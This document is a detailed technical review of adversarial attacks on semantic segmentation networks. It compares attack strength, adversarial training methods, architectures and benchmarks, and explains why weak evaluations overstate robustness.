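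| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy, plain cross-entropy | Accuracy, TsallisPGD | mIoU, plain cross-entropy | mIoU, TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | no attack | 95.3 | 95.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Cityscapes | 0.25/255 | 22.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Cityscapes | 0.5/255 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes | 1/255 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | no attack | 91.9 | 91.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
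| PASCAL VOC | 0.25/255 | 48.1 | 32.4 | 22.1 | 12.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.5/255 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | 1/255 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

PASCAL VOC has 21 classes, including the background, so random guessing would label about 4.8% of the pixels correctly. The attacked PSPNet does slightly worse than that at half a colour step, and at a full step it mislabels almost every pixel.

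On PASCAL VOC, the plain cross-entropy attack leaves accuracy at 48%, 23% and then 13% as the perturbation limit increases to 1/255. The remaining 13% reflects the weakness of the attack, since each of the other five leaves 1.1% or less at 1/255. An evaluator who ran only plain cross-entropy might mistake it for segmentation that survives attack. The TsallisPGD column is also only an upper limit, because masked cross-entropy lowers accuracy slightly more in one Cityscapes setting (to 6.5% at 0.25/255) and taking the worst result per image over all six attacks could only lower the scores.

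Accuracy under attack also depends on the dataset. At a quarter of a colour step, the same network design keeps 32% of its accuracy on PASCAL VOC and 7% on Cityscapes, so a defence needs a baseline from the dataset it is tested on. Croce and colleagues used SEA, their ensemble of three attacks, to test a newer network on PASCAL VOC, an ordinarily trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. It kept 70.0% accuracy at 0.25/255, 31.1% at 0.5/255 and 4.9% at 1/255. That is clearly more than PSPNet kept, despite the stronger evaluation, but the advantage nearly disappears at one full colour step (1/255).

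*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) used ALMAProx to search for the smallest change that makes 99% of an image's pixels wrong. On Cityscapes, the average size of that change was below 1/255 for every model tested, including DeepLabV3+ and the transformer-based SegFormer. In the paper's two illustrated examples, both for HRNet, 0.67/255 was enough for a PASCAL VOC image and 0.53/255 for a Cityscapes image. These results extend the baseline to several more designs, and the collapse happens at perturbation sizes consistent with those in the table.

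The table needs some caution because PSPNet is the only ordinarily trained network in it, and Matyasko and colleagues evaluated central crops, not whole images. The clean mIoU of 85.9% on PASCAL VOC is also hard to reconcile with the 68.9% that Halmosi and colleagues measured for an ordinarily trained PSPNet with nearly the same pixel accuracy. The reason for this difference is unclear. The difference affects how large the fall in mIoU looks, but it hardly changes the conclusion because the scores under attack are so low.

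All of these attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, but the results also place a loose upper limit on ℓ2 robustness. The PASCAL VOC crops that Croce and colleagues use measure 473 by 473 pixels, so each has 671,187 colour values. Changing every value by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 3.2. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget could make the same change, and so do at least as much damage. The ℓ∞ results don't show how well the models withstand smaller ℓ2 budgets or changes confined to one patch of the image.

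### Ten attacks at the usual budget

Most published defences are claimed to be robust at 8/255, eight times the perturbation budget that ruins an ordinary PSPNet. Several groups had reported segmentation models that survived attacks of this size and still performed about as well as ordinary models on clean images. Halmosi and colleagues found this suspicious because robust image classifiers are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images, so they retested the models with a much larger set of attacks.

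The evaluators ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result for each. Four attacks used the losses from the first version of SEA. Two were new attacks built on Adam, an optimiser that adapts its steps to past gradients. PAdam-CE raises the cross-entropy, and PAdam-Cos lowers the cosine similarity between the model's logits and the correct label map. The other four runs used methods that do not limit the perturbation to a fixed budget: ALMAProx, the related attack PDPGD, and the older DAG with two different step sizes. DAG keeps adding gradients from the pixels that are still correctly classified until it has flipped them all or runs out of iterations. If one of these methods produced a perturbation larger than 8/255, the evaluators cut it down to that budget.

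All six ordinarily trained models ended at 0.00% pixel accuracy. They were PSPNet and DeepLabv3, each on both PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, and two sizes of UPerNet on PASCAL VOC.

The more surprising results concern models that had some adversarial training. One was DDC-AT, a method that Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021 and that uses additional network branches during training. Like the PGD and SegPGD training recipes of the time, it fills half of each batch with attacked images and half with clean ones. Halmosi and colleagues tested twelve half-and-half models and also trained versions of the PGD and SegPGD models on attacked images alone. These are the results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, in percent:

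| Training attack | Attacked share of batch | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 93.1 | 0.00 | 66.3 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | half | 92.8 | 0.01 | 63.9 | 0.01 |
| PGD | half | 92.5 | 0.03 | 61.9 | 0.04 |
| SegPGD | half | 91.8 | 0.01 | 59.7 | 0.01 |
| PGD | all | 83.8 | 51.5 | 32.7 | 16.4 |
| SegPGD | all | 83.3 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 20.3 |

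The best of the twelve models trained on half clean and half attacked images kept 0.51% accuracy under attack. Only the models trained entirely on attacked images still classified a substantial share of pixels correctly, and their clean mIoU was about half that of the ordinary model. The SegPGD rows use versions that Halmosi and colleagues trained themselves with the published code, because the original weights were not public.

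Training only on attacked images does not guarantee robustness either. Croce and colleagues briefly trained a UPerNet this way, using two attack steps, and it kept just 2.6% accuracy at 4/255.

Half-and-half training helps, but only at budgets too small to matter much. In tests by Matyasko and colleagues on Cityscapes, DDC-AT's PSPNet kept 62.9% accuracy at 0.25/255, while the ordinary model kept 7.2%. At 0.5/255 they kept 27.3% and 0.2%, and at 1/255 DDC-AT kept 4.1%. Halmosi and colleagues saw the same shift in their minimum-perturbation tests but called it practically insignificant, because it occurs at perturbations smaller than one colour step in an ordinary image file.

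Published clean scores for the same method also vary with how evaluators prepare the images, which alone can account for a gap of a few points between two publications. DDC-AT's PSPNet on PASCAL VOC has a clean mIoU of 67.5% according to Halmosi and colleagues, 76.0% in the attack comparison by Croce and colleagues, and 76.9% according to Matyasko and colleagues. Halmosi and colleagues attacked whole images, and the other two groups attacked central crops. The developers of DDC-AT cut each image into overlapping tiles and averaged the overlapping predictions, which improves the score. On clean images, they also averaged in the prediction for a mirrored copy.

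Attacking full-size images takes a lot of memory and time, which is a practical reason to shrink or crop them. Rony and colleagues report that computing the gradient for one full-size Cityscapes image takes about 22 GiB of memory with a large HRNet, and that an attack can take tens or hundreds of seconds per image. Halmosi and colleagues halved the width and height of the Cityscapes images before attacking them.

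### One model, very different scores

DDC-AT had looked robust because its developers' attacks happened to work badly against it. The results for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes show how widely one model's score can vary at a fixed budget of 8/255. The scores are mIoU percentages, which Halmosi and colleagues computed for each image and then averaged.

| Attack | Ordinary training | DDC-AT | PGD, all images attacked |
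|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.2 | 49.6 | 33.4 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 33.5 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 33.5 |
| PDPGD | 1.5 | 11.2 | 32.3 |
| ALMAProx | 1.9 | 1.4 | 30.9 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.4 | 1.1 | 20.7 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.2 |
| Worst of all ten per image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 |

Under DAG with the small step size, DDC-AT keeps more than nine tenths of its clean score. Under PAdam-Cos it keeps about one hundredth. Tripling DAG's step size is enough to cut the score by more than half, so a careless choice of one setting can make the difference between an apparently robust model and a doubtful one. (The paper's supplement prints the same numbers beside different attack names, but only the labels in the main text fit its finding that PAdam-Cos is usually the best single attack on ordinary models.)

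The last column has an even clearer sign of a failed attack. Under DAG, the fully adversarial model scores 33.5%, slightly more than on clean images, whereas under the Jensen-Shannon loss it falls to 17.2%. DAG doesn't try to keep its perturbation small, and an oversized perturbation may lose its effect when the evaluators cut it down to 8/255.

DAG differs from PAdam-Cos in its optimiser and its stopping rule as well as its objective. An earlier experiment isolates the objective. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked PSPNet on Cityscapes with a budget of 0.03, or roughly 8/255, and designed an attack that also disturbs the features inside the network. With $b(x)$ for the output of the backbone and $z$ for a random vector, it solves

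$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \tfrac12\,L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\tfrac12\cos\big(b(x+\delta),z\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second pulls the features towards an arbitrary direction that almost certainly has little to do with the image's content. After 120 iterations of Adam, DDC-AT kept 13.0% mIoU when the attack used only the first term and 0.5% when it used both.

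The extra term also reverses the ranking of two models. When the attack uses cross-entropy alone, DDC-AT scores 13.0% and a PSPNet trained entirely on attacked images scores 11.2%. When each image is scored on its worst result across all the attacks, DDC-AT falls to 0.5% and the PSPNet to 10.1%.

Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that half-and-half training causes gradient masking, which mainly hinders the kind of attack used in training. Two observations support this explanation. The PSPNet trained on half-attacked batches resisted PGD better than the one trained only on attacked images, even though it was trained on fewer of them, but it collapsed under the feature attack. ALMAProx also failed to reach 99% wrong pixels on many images for the half-and-half models, but it succeeded against all the models trained on full adversarial batches, using large perturbations. Halmosi and Jelasity call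 their explanation speculative and did not test it directly.

Six steps of plain PGD are enough to break the ordinary model at this budget, cutting its mIoU from 74.6% to 2.1%. Evaluations with weak attacks overestimate the robustness of ordinary models mainly at budgets around or below one colour step, and of partly defended models at much larger budgets.

### An adversarially trained yardstick

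An adversarially trained model gives a sense of how much accuracy a successful defence would keep. Matyasko and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained UPerNet of Croce and colleagues on PASCAL VOC. This model was trained only on attacked images, made with five attack steps and a budget of 4/255. It scores 92.7% accuracy and 75.2% mIoU on clean images. Under TsallisPGD, its accuracy and mIoU were 88.7% and 64.7% at 4/255, 72.8% and 39.0% at 8/255, and 30.7% and 9.7% at 12/255.

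Croce and colleagues ran SEA on both an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of this network, so the two can be compared directly. The ordinary version keeps 70.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.25/255 and 31.1% at 0.5/255. The adversarially trained version keeps similar accuracy at much larger budgets, with 71.7% at 8/255 and 28.1% at 12/255. Adversarial training therefore lets the network withstand a budget 24 to 32 times as large for about the same loss of accuracy. A defence without adversarial training that doubled or tripled the tolerable budget would be a real improvement on the ordinary version, but still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

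This model loses little clean accuracy. At least for pixel accuracy, that counts against Halmosi and Jelasity's rule of thumb that a model with high clean accuracy is unlikely to be robust.

The adversarially trained model used for comparison is a reference point only for its own dataset, PASCAL VOC. On ADE20K, a UPerNet trained by the same method has 70.5% accuracy without an attack, but TsallisPGD reduces this to 27.5% at 8/255 and 3.4% at 12/255. Attacks that use plain cross-entropy overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained models too. On PASCAL VOC at 12/255, such an attack leaves the comparison model with 53.1% accuracy, 22 points more than TsallisPGD does.

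### Small objects go first

An accuracy of 72% under attack could mean that the model misses about a quarter of every object, or that it still segments large objects but misses small ones. Halmosi and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing the usual pooled mIoU with the image-wise average. Suppose one image contains a 90-pixel bird and another a 10-pixel bird, and an attack makes the model miss only the small one. The pooled IoU for birds is then 90 out of 100 pixels, or 90%, but the image-wise IoU is 100% in the first image and 0% in the second, which averages to 50%.

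Two adversarially trained UPerNets of the yardstick type showed a similar gap. Under the ten attacks at 8/255, the smaller one fell from 72.1% to 32.8% by the pooled score and from 74.1% to 13.2% by the image-wise score. A PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images had a pooled score of 5.9% and an image-wise score of 13.3% under the same attacks. The UPerNet's pooled score was therefore more than five times the PSPNet's, although their image-wise scores were nearly equal.

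Their explanation is that the UPerNet learns to preserve its predictions for large objects at the expense of small ones. The predicted maps for two photographs of birds fit this account. The attacks removed the small birds completely but left much of the large bird, especially in the UPerNet's prediction. Example images like these and the gap between the averages suggest a general pattern, but neither directly measures the effect of object size.

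Background pixels complicate the comparison because they make up 74% of the PASCAL VOC validation set. A program that ignored the image and labelled everything as background would have 74% accuracy, and no attack could change its output. Its pooled mIoU would be only 3.5% (74% divided by 21 classes). The yardstick UPerNet's accuracy under the ten attacks is lower, at 71.8%, and only its mIoU of 32.8% shows that it still recognises objects. When Halmosi and colleagues left out the background pixels, accuracy under attack was 53.0% for the UPerNet and 9.1% for the SegPGD-trained PSPNet. The image-wise scores were then 7.3% and 3.6%, which put the UPerNet ahead after all, though both scores were very low.

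At 8/255, an ordinary model loses both large and small objects, so the two can't be compared. At 0.25/255, a quarter of a colour step, some objects remain, and mIoU falls faster than accuracy. In tests by Croce and colleagues, masked cross-entropy reduced the ordinary UPerNet's accuracy from 93.4% to 71.2% and its mIoU from 77.2% to 39.6%. This looks like the same bias, but evenly spread errors could also produce it. If an attack on a perfect model relabelled a random quarter of all pixels, the mislabelled background would create so many false positives for the 20 object classes that mIoU would drop to about 40%, assuming those classes are equally common. Telling the two explanations apart would require image-wise scores at these small budgets.

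## Does any network architecture resist attacks by itself?

No ordinarily trained segmentation network tested so far keeps useful accuracy under a strong white-box attack at 8/255. Designs differ in how quickly an attack breaks them, and some keep more accuracy than others under much smaller perturbations. Several early claims of built-in robustness relied on attacks that stopped after a few steps, when a network that fails slowly can still appear robust.

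### Residual connections and multiple scales

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2018) compares eight segmentation networks on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. The weights of E-Net take up 1.5 MB, while those of DilatedNet, the largest network, take up 512.6 MB. Some networks have a VGG backbone, a plain chain of layers. Others have a ResNet backbone, in which each block has a residual connection that adds the block's input $x$ to the result of its computation, $F(x)$.

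The main results come from two attacks. One was FGSM, the single-step attack. The other was an iterative attack that pushed each pixel towards the class that the network considered least likely there. The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 32 steps of the 8-bit colour scale. Each iteration changed a colour value by one step, and the number of iterations was

$$\min\big(\varepsilon+4,\ \lceil 1.25\,\varepsilon\rceil\big).$$

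The iterative attack runs ten iterations at a budget of 8, but only one at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. By contrast, a 300-iteration attack at a budget of 0.5, or half a colour step, leaves an ordinary PSPNet with almost no accuracy.

Arnab and colleagues measured robustness as an IoU ratio, the IoU under attack divided by the IoU on clean images. A network whose IoU falls from 50% to 15% has a better ratio (30%) than one whose IoU falls from 80% to 20% (25%), even though its IoU under attack is lower. They also computed absolute scores, which usually ranked the networks similarly.

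Networks with ResNet backbones generally kept more of their clean IoU under attack than networks with VGG backbones. Under the iterative attack at a budget of 8, a fully convolutional network (FCN) kept 26.4% of its clean IoU with a ResNet backbone and 15.2% with a VGG backbone. The number of parameters mattered much less. On Cityscapes, E-Net and ICNet, two small networks with many residual connections, often did about as well as DilatedNet, which has 341 times as many parameters as E-Net. Removing DilatedNet's context module made it slightly more robust, although the module improves clean accuracy. Arnab and colleagues could not explain the effect of residual connections and called it an open question.

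They recommended Deeplab v2 with multiscale processing for safety-critical uses. This network analyses the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its resolution with the same weights, enlarges the three results to a common size, and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. The table shows the percentage of its clean IoU that each version kept under white-box attacks with a budget of 8.

| Resolution used by Deeplab v2 | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
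|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.3 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 39.7 | 17.9 |
| 100% | 37.7 | 15.5 |
| All three | 53.1 | 21.5 |

Multiscale Deeplab v2 led the best single-scale version by 13.4 points under the one-step attack but by only 3.5 points under the stronger iterative attack. The two attacks also have different goals, so the number of steps may not be the only reason the lead shrank. Under the iterative attack, the FCN with a ResNet backbone kept a larger share of its IoU than the recommended network did. Single-scale Deeplab v2 at full resolution also has a ResNet backbone but kept hardly more than the FCN with VGG, so residual connections alone evidently did not determine how much IoU a network kept.

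Arnab and colleagues attributed the multiscale result to the way convolutional networks respond differently to the same image at different sizes, so a perturbation that works at one size may do little at another. When they computed an iterative perturbation at full resolution, the half-resolution version of the network kept 96.9% of its IoU under that perturbation. But when they computed the perturbation on the multiscale network, whose gradient combines all three resolutions, the single-scale versions kept only 16.8% to 20.4%. One perturbation can therefore work at every scale if the attacker uses every scale to compute it. They predicted that the same method would defeat a defence for classifiers that randomly resizes the image before classification.

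Later attacks undermined the recommendation to rely on such designs. In the 2018 tests, PSPNet kept 27.9% of its clean IoU on PASCAL VOC under a one-step attack with a budget of 32/255. Agnihotri and colleagues used a quarter of that budget, 8/255, to attack another ordinarily trained PSPNet on the same dataset, which had a clean mIoU of 76.9%. The table gives mIoU in percent, and BIM is PGD without a random starting point.

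| Iterations | BIM | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.90 | 10.39 | 9.11 |
| 4 | 7.59 | 3.86 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 5.57 | 2.62 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 1.88 | 0.13 |

PSPNet has residual connections, but they did not make it robust to these attacks. Two iterations of BIM reduce its score to about a quarter of the clean score, and ten iterations with a more effective attack loss reduce it to less than a five-hundredth of the clean score.

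A 2018 result had already suggested that the iterative attack was too weak. On Cityscapes, the one-step attack did more damage than the iterative one at large budgets, leaving PSPNet with 2.5% of its clean IoU at a budget of 32. An iterative attack can reach every perturbation that a one-step attack can, so a well-optimised iterative attack should do at least as much damage. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a property of the dataset caused the discrepancy. The least-likely-class target may also have contributed, since it is harder to reach than just any wrong label.

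### A layer that hid the gradient

Arnab and colleagues also studied conditional random fields (CRFs), whose apparent robustness was misleading. A CRF is a processing step that encourages pixels to share a label if they are close together or look alike. The network CRF-RNN adds a CRF to an FCN and trains the two together. It was clearly more robust than the plain FCN against untargeted attacks on PASCAL VOC.

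Arnab and colleagues varied the width of the CRF's smoothing filters to test whether the CRF resists attacks by smoothing out the perturbation, which resembles fine noise. Robustness rose with the confidence of the final predictions, but not with more smoothing. The mean probability of the top class was 99.1% with the CRF and 95.2% without it.

High confidence weakens an attack based on cross-entropy, because a pixel's contribution to the gradient shrinks with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the label. The gradient therefore gives little information about how to change pixels that the network classifies with high confidence. When the label is the network's own prediction, $1-p$ is 0.009 at a probability of 0.991 and about five times as large, 0.048, at 0.952.

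Two further attacks showed that the CRF had masked the gradient without removing the harmful perturbations. The first computed FGSM perturbations on the FCN without the CRF and applied them to the full network. These did more damage than perturbations computed on the full network itself, which is unusual for a transfer attack. The second pushed pixel predictions towards the least likely class. Its loss starts high even when the network is confident in its original prediction, so the gradient remains useful. The CRF gave practically no protection against this attack. Its real benefit was better accuracy on clean images.

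### Rankings that depend on the number of steps

A weak attack can also give the wrong ranking of two networks. Under SegPGD, PSPNet ranked above DeepLabV3 after three iterations but below it after five. Agnihotri and colleagues used a ResNet-50 backbone for both networks, which had nearly equal clean scores on PASCAL VOC (76.8% and 76.2% mIoU).

The settings may explain why three iterations are too few. The step size of 0.01 equals 2.55 levels on the 8-bit scale, so three iterations can move a colour value by at most 7.65 levels. CosPGD starts from a random perturbation within the budget. A value that starts 8 levels below the original and should end 8 levels above it has to move 16 levels, which takes seven iterations. A very short attack therefore partly measures how well the random start suited each network. Loss design also matters, since CosPGD gave the later ranking within the same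 three iterations.

The corrected ranking is little help in choosing a network. CosPGD brings DeepLabV3 close to zero after 100 iterations, so its advantage is that its mIoU falls slightly more slowly. An attacker also does not need access to the network in use. With a budget of 8/255, perturbations computed with 20 iterations of CosPGD on DeepLabV3 reduced PSPNet from 76.8% to 1.2% mIoU, and those computed on PSPNet reduced DeepLabV3 from 76.2% to 1.7%. Plain PGD left the attacked network with about 5% in both cases.

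In the 2018 results, by contrast, iterative perturbations barely transferred. An FCN kept 80.3% of its clean IoU under a perturbation computed at full resolution on Deeplab v2, which had the same kind of ResNet backbone. The choice of target probably explains much of the difference. The earlier attack steered pixels towards classes to which one particular network assigned low probability, while PGD and CosPGD could push them towards any wrong class. Two designs can easily share a weakness to attacks that can use any wrong class, especially if their backbones are alike.

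Transformers do not resist attacks by themselves either. They use attention, which lets each part of the image draw on information from distant parts, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring values. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked the smallest version of the transformer-based SegFormer on ADE20K. The values are mIoU in percent.

| Budget | Attack | 3 iterations | 10 iterations | 100 iterations |
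|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 8.45 | 5.36 | 3.30 |
| 2/255 | SegPGD | 5.80 | 3.69 | 2.19 |
| 2/255 | CosPGD | 5.37 | 2.18 | 1.37 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 3.38 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 8/255 | SegPGD | 2.31 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 8/255 | CosPGD | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores at 2/255 may still overstate the model's robustness. The step size was again 2.55 colour levels, which is larger than the budget of 2, so a single step from the original value exceeds the limit and the projection cuts it back. The attack could therefore make only coarse corrections, and smaller steps might have found more damaging perturbations.

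### Seventy-six checkpoints under the same attacks

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* extends the comparison to 76 segmentation checkpoints (sets of trained weights). Each is a different combination of architecture, backbone and training dataset, so there are far fewer designs than checkpoints. The seven architectures are U-Net, PSPNet, DeepLabV3, DeepLabV3+, UPerNet, SegFormer and Mask2Former, and the 21 backbones range from ResNets to large recent networks. The checkpoints were trained on ADE20K, Cityscapes or PASCAL VOC. A fourth dataset, ACDC, supplies street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness for testing.

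The benchmark defines two summary scores. The reliability measure, ReM, is the lowest mIoU under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, each run for 20 iterations. The generalisation ability measure, GAM, is the lowest mIoU under 15 common corruptions, which include noise, blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression:

$$\text{ReM}^{\varepsilon}_{20}=\min_{a\,\in\,\text{attacks}}\text{mIoU}_a,\qquad \text{GAM}_3=\min_{c\,\in\,\text{corruptions}}\text{mIoU}_c .$$

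The subscript 3 is the severity of the corruptions on a scale from 1 to 5. Because GAM takes the minimum, a network that scores 60% under fourteen corruptions and 10% under the fifteenth has a GAM of 10%, even though its average is about 57%. The benchmark's main findings stay the same when averages replace the minimum.

ReM is less strict than "worst case" suggests, because it uses only 20 iterations and picks the most damaging attack for the whole dataset, whereas SEA picks the most damaging attack for each image.

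At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the choice of architecture hardly matters, because almost every checkpoint scores near zero. Clean accuracy and robustness show no correlation in the benchmark at this budget, since the robustness scores barely differ. Segmentation networks have become much more accurate without becoming comparably more robust.

Mask2Former at first looked like a partial exception because it appeared slightly more robust than the other networks after 20 iterations of PGD. The benchmark could attack it only with PGD. SegPGD and CosPGD need a separate loss for each pixel, but Mask2Former outputs a set of masks, each with a class, instead of scoring every class at each pixel.

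A second test reversed that impression. Under 40 iterations of PGD with a smaller budget of 2/255, Mask2Former's mIoU on ADE20K fell to 0.35% and a small SegFormer's fell to 3.8%. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* concludes that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack". (The benchmark labels the SegFormer as the second-smallest version, but Agnihotri and colleagues had published the same mIoU and class accuracy for the smallest version.) Elsewhere, the benchmark still uses Mask2Former as evidence that a smaller network can be more robust than the much larger InternImage. That comparison is uneven because it uses InternImage's worst score under three attacks but Mask2Former's score under one of the weaker ones.

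### Why the ℓ2 results look better

SegFormer and InternImage checkpoints with large backbones keep some of their accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Networks that are more accurate on clean images generally also score higher under these attacks. How much this apparent robustness means depends on the size of the attack budget.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* gives the ℓ2 budget as 64 and states that it follows the CosPGD experiments, which used 64/255 with colour values between 0 and 1. The two budgets are the same if 64 refers to a colour scale of 0 to 255, but some of the benchmark's figure captions give 8/255.

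An ℓ2 budget of 64 colour steps, spread evenly over the 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 image, allows each value to change by about 0.07 steps (64/√786,432). The ℓ∞ budget allows every value to change by 8 steps at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm about 110 times as large. Even the smallest ℓ∞ budget in the PSPNet tests, a quarter of a step, allows an ℓ2 norm about 3.5 times as large as this ℓ2 budget does.

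If the ℓ2 budget were 64 on the scale from 0 to 1, it would permit every perturbation that the ℓ∞ attack can use, because changing every value of the same image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only about 28. A well-optimised ℓ2 attack would then be at least as damaging as the ℓ∞ attack. Since the networks did better under ℓ2, either the budget was the smaller one or the attack used only a fraction of it. Neither would show that these networks resist ℓ2 attacks in general.

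The correlation between robustness and clean accuracy is also partly a result of measuring absolute scores under a mild attack. If two networks with clean scores of 50% and 40% each lose two fifths of their score, they end up with 30% and 24%, so the more accurate network looks more robust even though both lost the same share. Crediting a design with robustness therefore requires both the absolute score under attack and its ratio to the clean score. The absolute score measures how good the remaining segmentation is, and the ratio shows whether the design reduced the damage or only started from a higher clean score.

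In the segmentation benchmark, the number of parameters correlates moderately with clean accuracy and more weakly with either kind of robustness. Scores on ADE20K and Cityscapes correlate strongly for clean images but only weakly under ℓ2 attacks and under corruptions, so the most robust architecture on one dataset may not be the most robust on another.

### Robustness to noise and weather is a different property

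In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, architectures differ most clearly under common corruptions. Checkpoints with backbones that the benchmark classes as transformers keep markedly more accuracy than those with convolutional backbones. InternImage does best but still loses a good deal of accuracy, while DeepLabV3 generalises poorly.

The benchmark counts InternImage among the transformers, but it is a convolutional network. Its inventors describe it as built on deformable convolutions, whose filters can shift their sampling points. InternImage was the most successful network in the comparison, so its result is evidence against a simple rule that attention brings robustness. The convolutional group consists mainly of ResNets, which are much older than the other backbones, so differences in age, size and pretraining could explain some of the gap between the groups.

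The corruption scores seem to predict performance in real conditions. For networks trained on Cityscapes, the average score across the 15 artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with the score on ACDC. Among individual corruptions, artificial snow was a good predictor, while brightness changes and artificial fog were weak ones. This supports using the average to compare how well networks handle bad weather, but the corruptions are not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, as attacks are.

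Adversarial robustness is only loosely connected to corruption robustness. Under ℓ∞ attacks, there is no meaningful correlation to measure. Under ℓ2 attacks, the benchmark's main analysis describes the correlation as positive but not strong, and its appendix reports a lack of high correlation. Its summary nevertheless lists a strong correlation between clean accuracy, ℓ2 robustness and corruption robustness. The more cautious description fits the evidence better, because InternImage is notably robust to corruptions but still collapses under ℓ∞ attacks.

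The benchmark's object detection results are similar. A detector outputs boxes around objects instead of one value per pixel, but it often shares a backbone with a segmentation network. The benchmark scores 61 detectors by mean average precision, which combines how many objects they find with how many of their detections are right. More accurate detectors tended to be more robust to corruptions, but clean accuracy was at most weakly related to robustness under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

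A few detectors with large backbones kept comparatively high scores under attack, and most of them used Swin, a transformer. The same detector, TOOD, was relatively robust with a Swin backbone but among the least robust with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. However, the benchmark used only BIM and PGD attacks with generic losses. According to the benchmark, these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detectors. The detection scores are therefore weaker evidence than the segmentation results.

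### Changing how a network resizes its features

Some designers change the network to remove a suspected cause of its vulnerability to attacks, such as downsampling. Most backbones shrink their feature maps in several stages, often by keeping only every second value in each direction.

Suppose an attacker adds the pattern +8, −8, +8, −8 to a row of values. The average change is zero, but if the network keeps only the odd-numbered values, every remaining value has shifted by +8. The fine pattern has become a broad one that was never in the image. Signal engineers call this aliasing, and their standard remedy is to remove patterns too fine for the smaller grid before shrinking the map. In this example, averaging each pair of neighbours first would cancel the +8 and −8.

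In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues built this remedy into a layer called FrequencyLowCut pooling. They proposed it to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network adversarially trained with a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to attacks with more steps. Because they used the layer mainly to support adversarial training, their results are weak evidence about ordinarily trained networks.

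The filter in alias-free downsampling removes fine patterns but leaves coarse ones in place. If an attacker adds 8 to every value in a row, averaging neighbours passes the full shift to the next layer. A white-box attack computes its gradient through the filter, so it automatically favours patterns that get through. Alias-free downsampling can therefore force an attacker to use different perturbations, but it does not ensure that the harmful ones are removed.

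Upsampling has a related problem. A segmentation network has to enlarge its coarse features to the size of the image, and some networks learn to do this with a transposed convolution. This layer spreads each coarse value over several fine positions, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. If a one-dimensional layer doubles the resolution with a kernel three positions wide, the fine positions alternately receive contributions from one coarse value and from two. This unevenness can produce a checkerboard pattern. With a kernel eleven positions wide, the number of contributions alternates between five and six, which is much more even.

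Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper argue for larger upsampling kernels in *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (2024), because each output can then draw on more of its surroundings. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists this work among the design changes that improve robustness independently of the training method. However, a better upsampling layer can't correct errors in the features it receives from the backbone. If an attack has already made a pedestrian's features look like those of a road, the model will still predict road, even if the edges are cleaner. PSPNet and DeepLabV3 enlarge their final scores by fixed interpolation, which doesn't create checkerboard artifacts, but both fail completely under attacks of size 8/255.

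Any improvement from such a layer should remain after hundreds of attack iterations with a loss designed for segmentation, and it should appear in the absolute mIoU under attack as well as in the share of clean mIoU that the network keeps.

### Training one network for several tasks

A network can share one backbone between several tasks, such as segmentation and depth estimation. Mao and colleagues argued in 2020 that this makes it harder to attack. Their reasoning concerns the gradient of the combined loss. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of task $m$ with respect to the image. If the gradients of $M$ tasks are uncorrelated, have zero mean and have the same expected squared length $\sigma^2$, their average satisfies

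$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m\right\rVert_2^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\cdot M\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The typical length of the combined gradient is thus proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$. With four such tasks it is half as long as with one, so a small perturbation raises the average loss by about half as much. A perturbation that raises the loss on one task may lower it on another, so the attacker has to trade off between tasks.

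An attacker who only wants to ruin the segmentation can ignore the other outputs and follow the segmentation gradient alone, and the formula does not apply to that case. Joint training protects the segmentation from this attacker only if it changes the shared features so that the segmentation itself becomes less sensitive. Mao and colleagues reported such a benefit for individual tasks. Klingner and colleagues pursued the same idea in 2020 by training segmentation together with depth estimation, which can be learned from video without depth labels.

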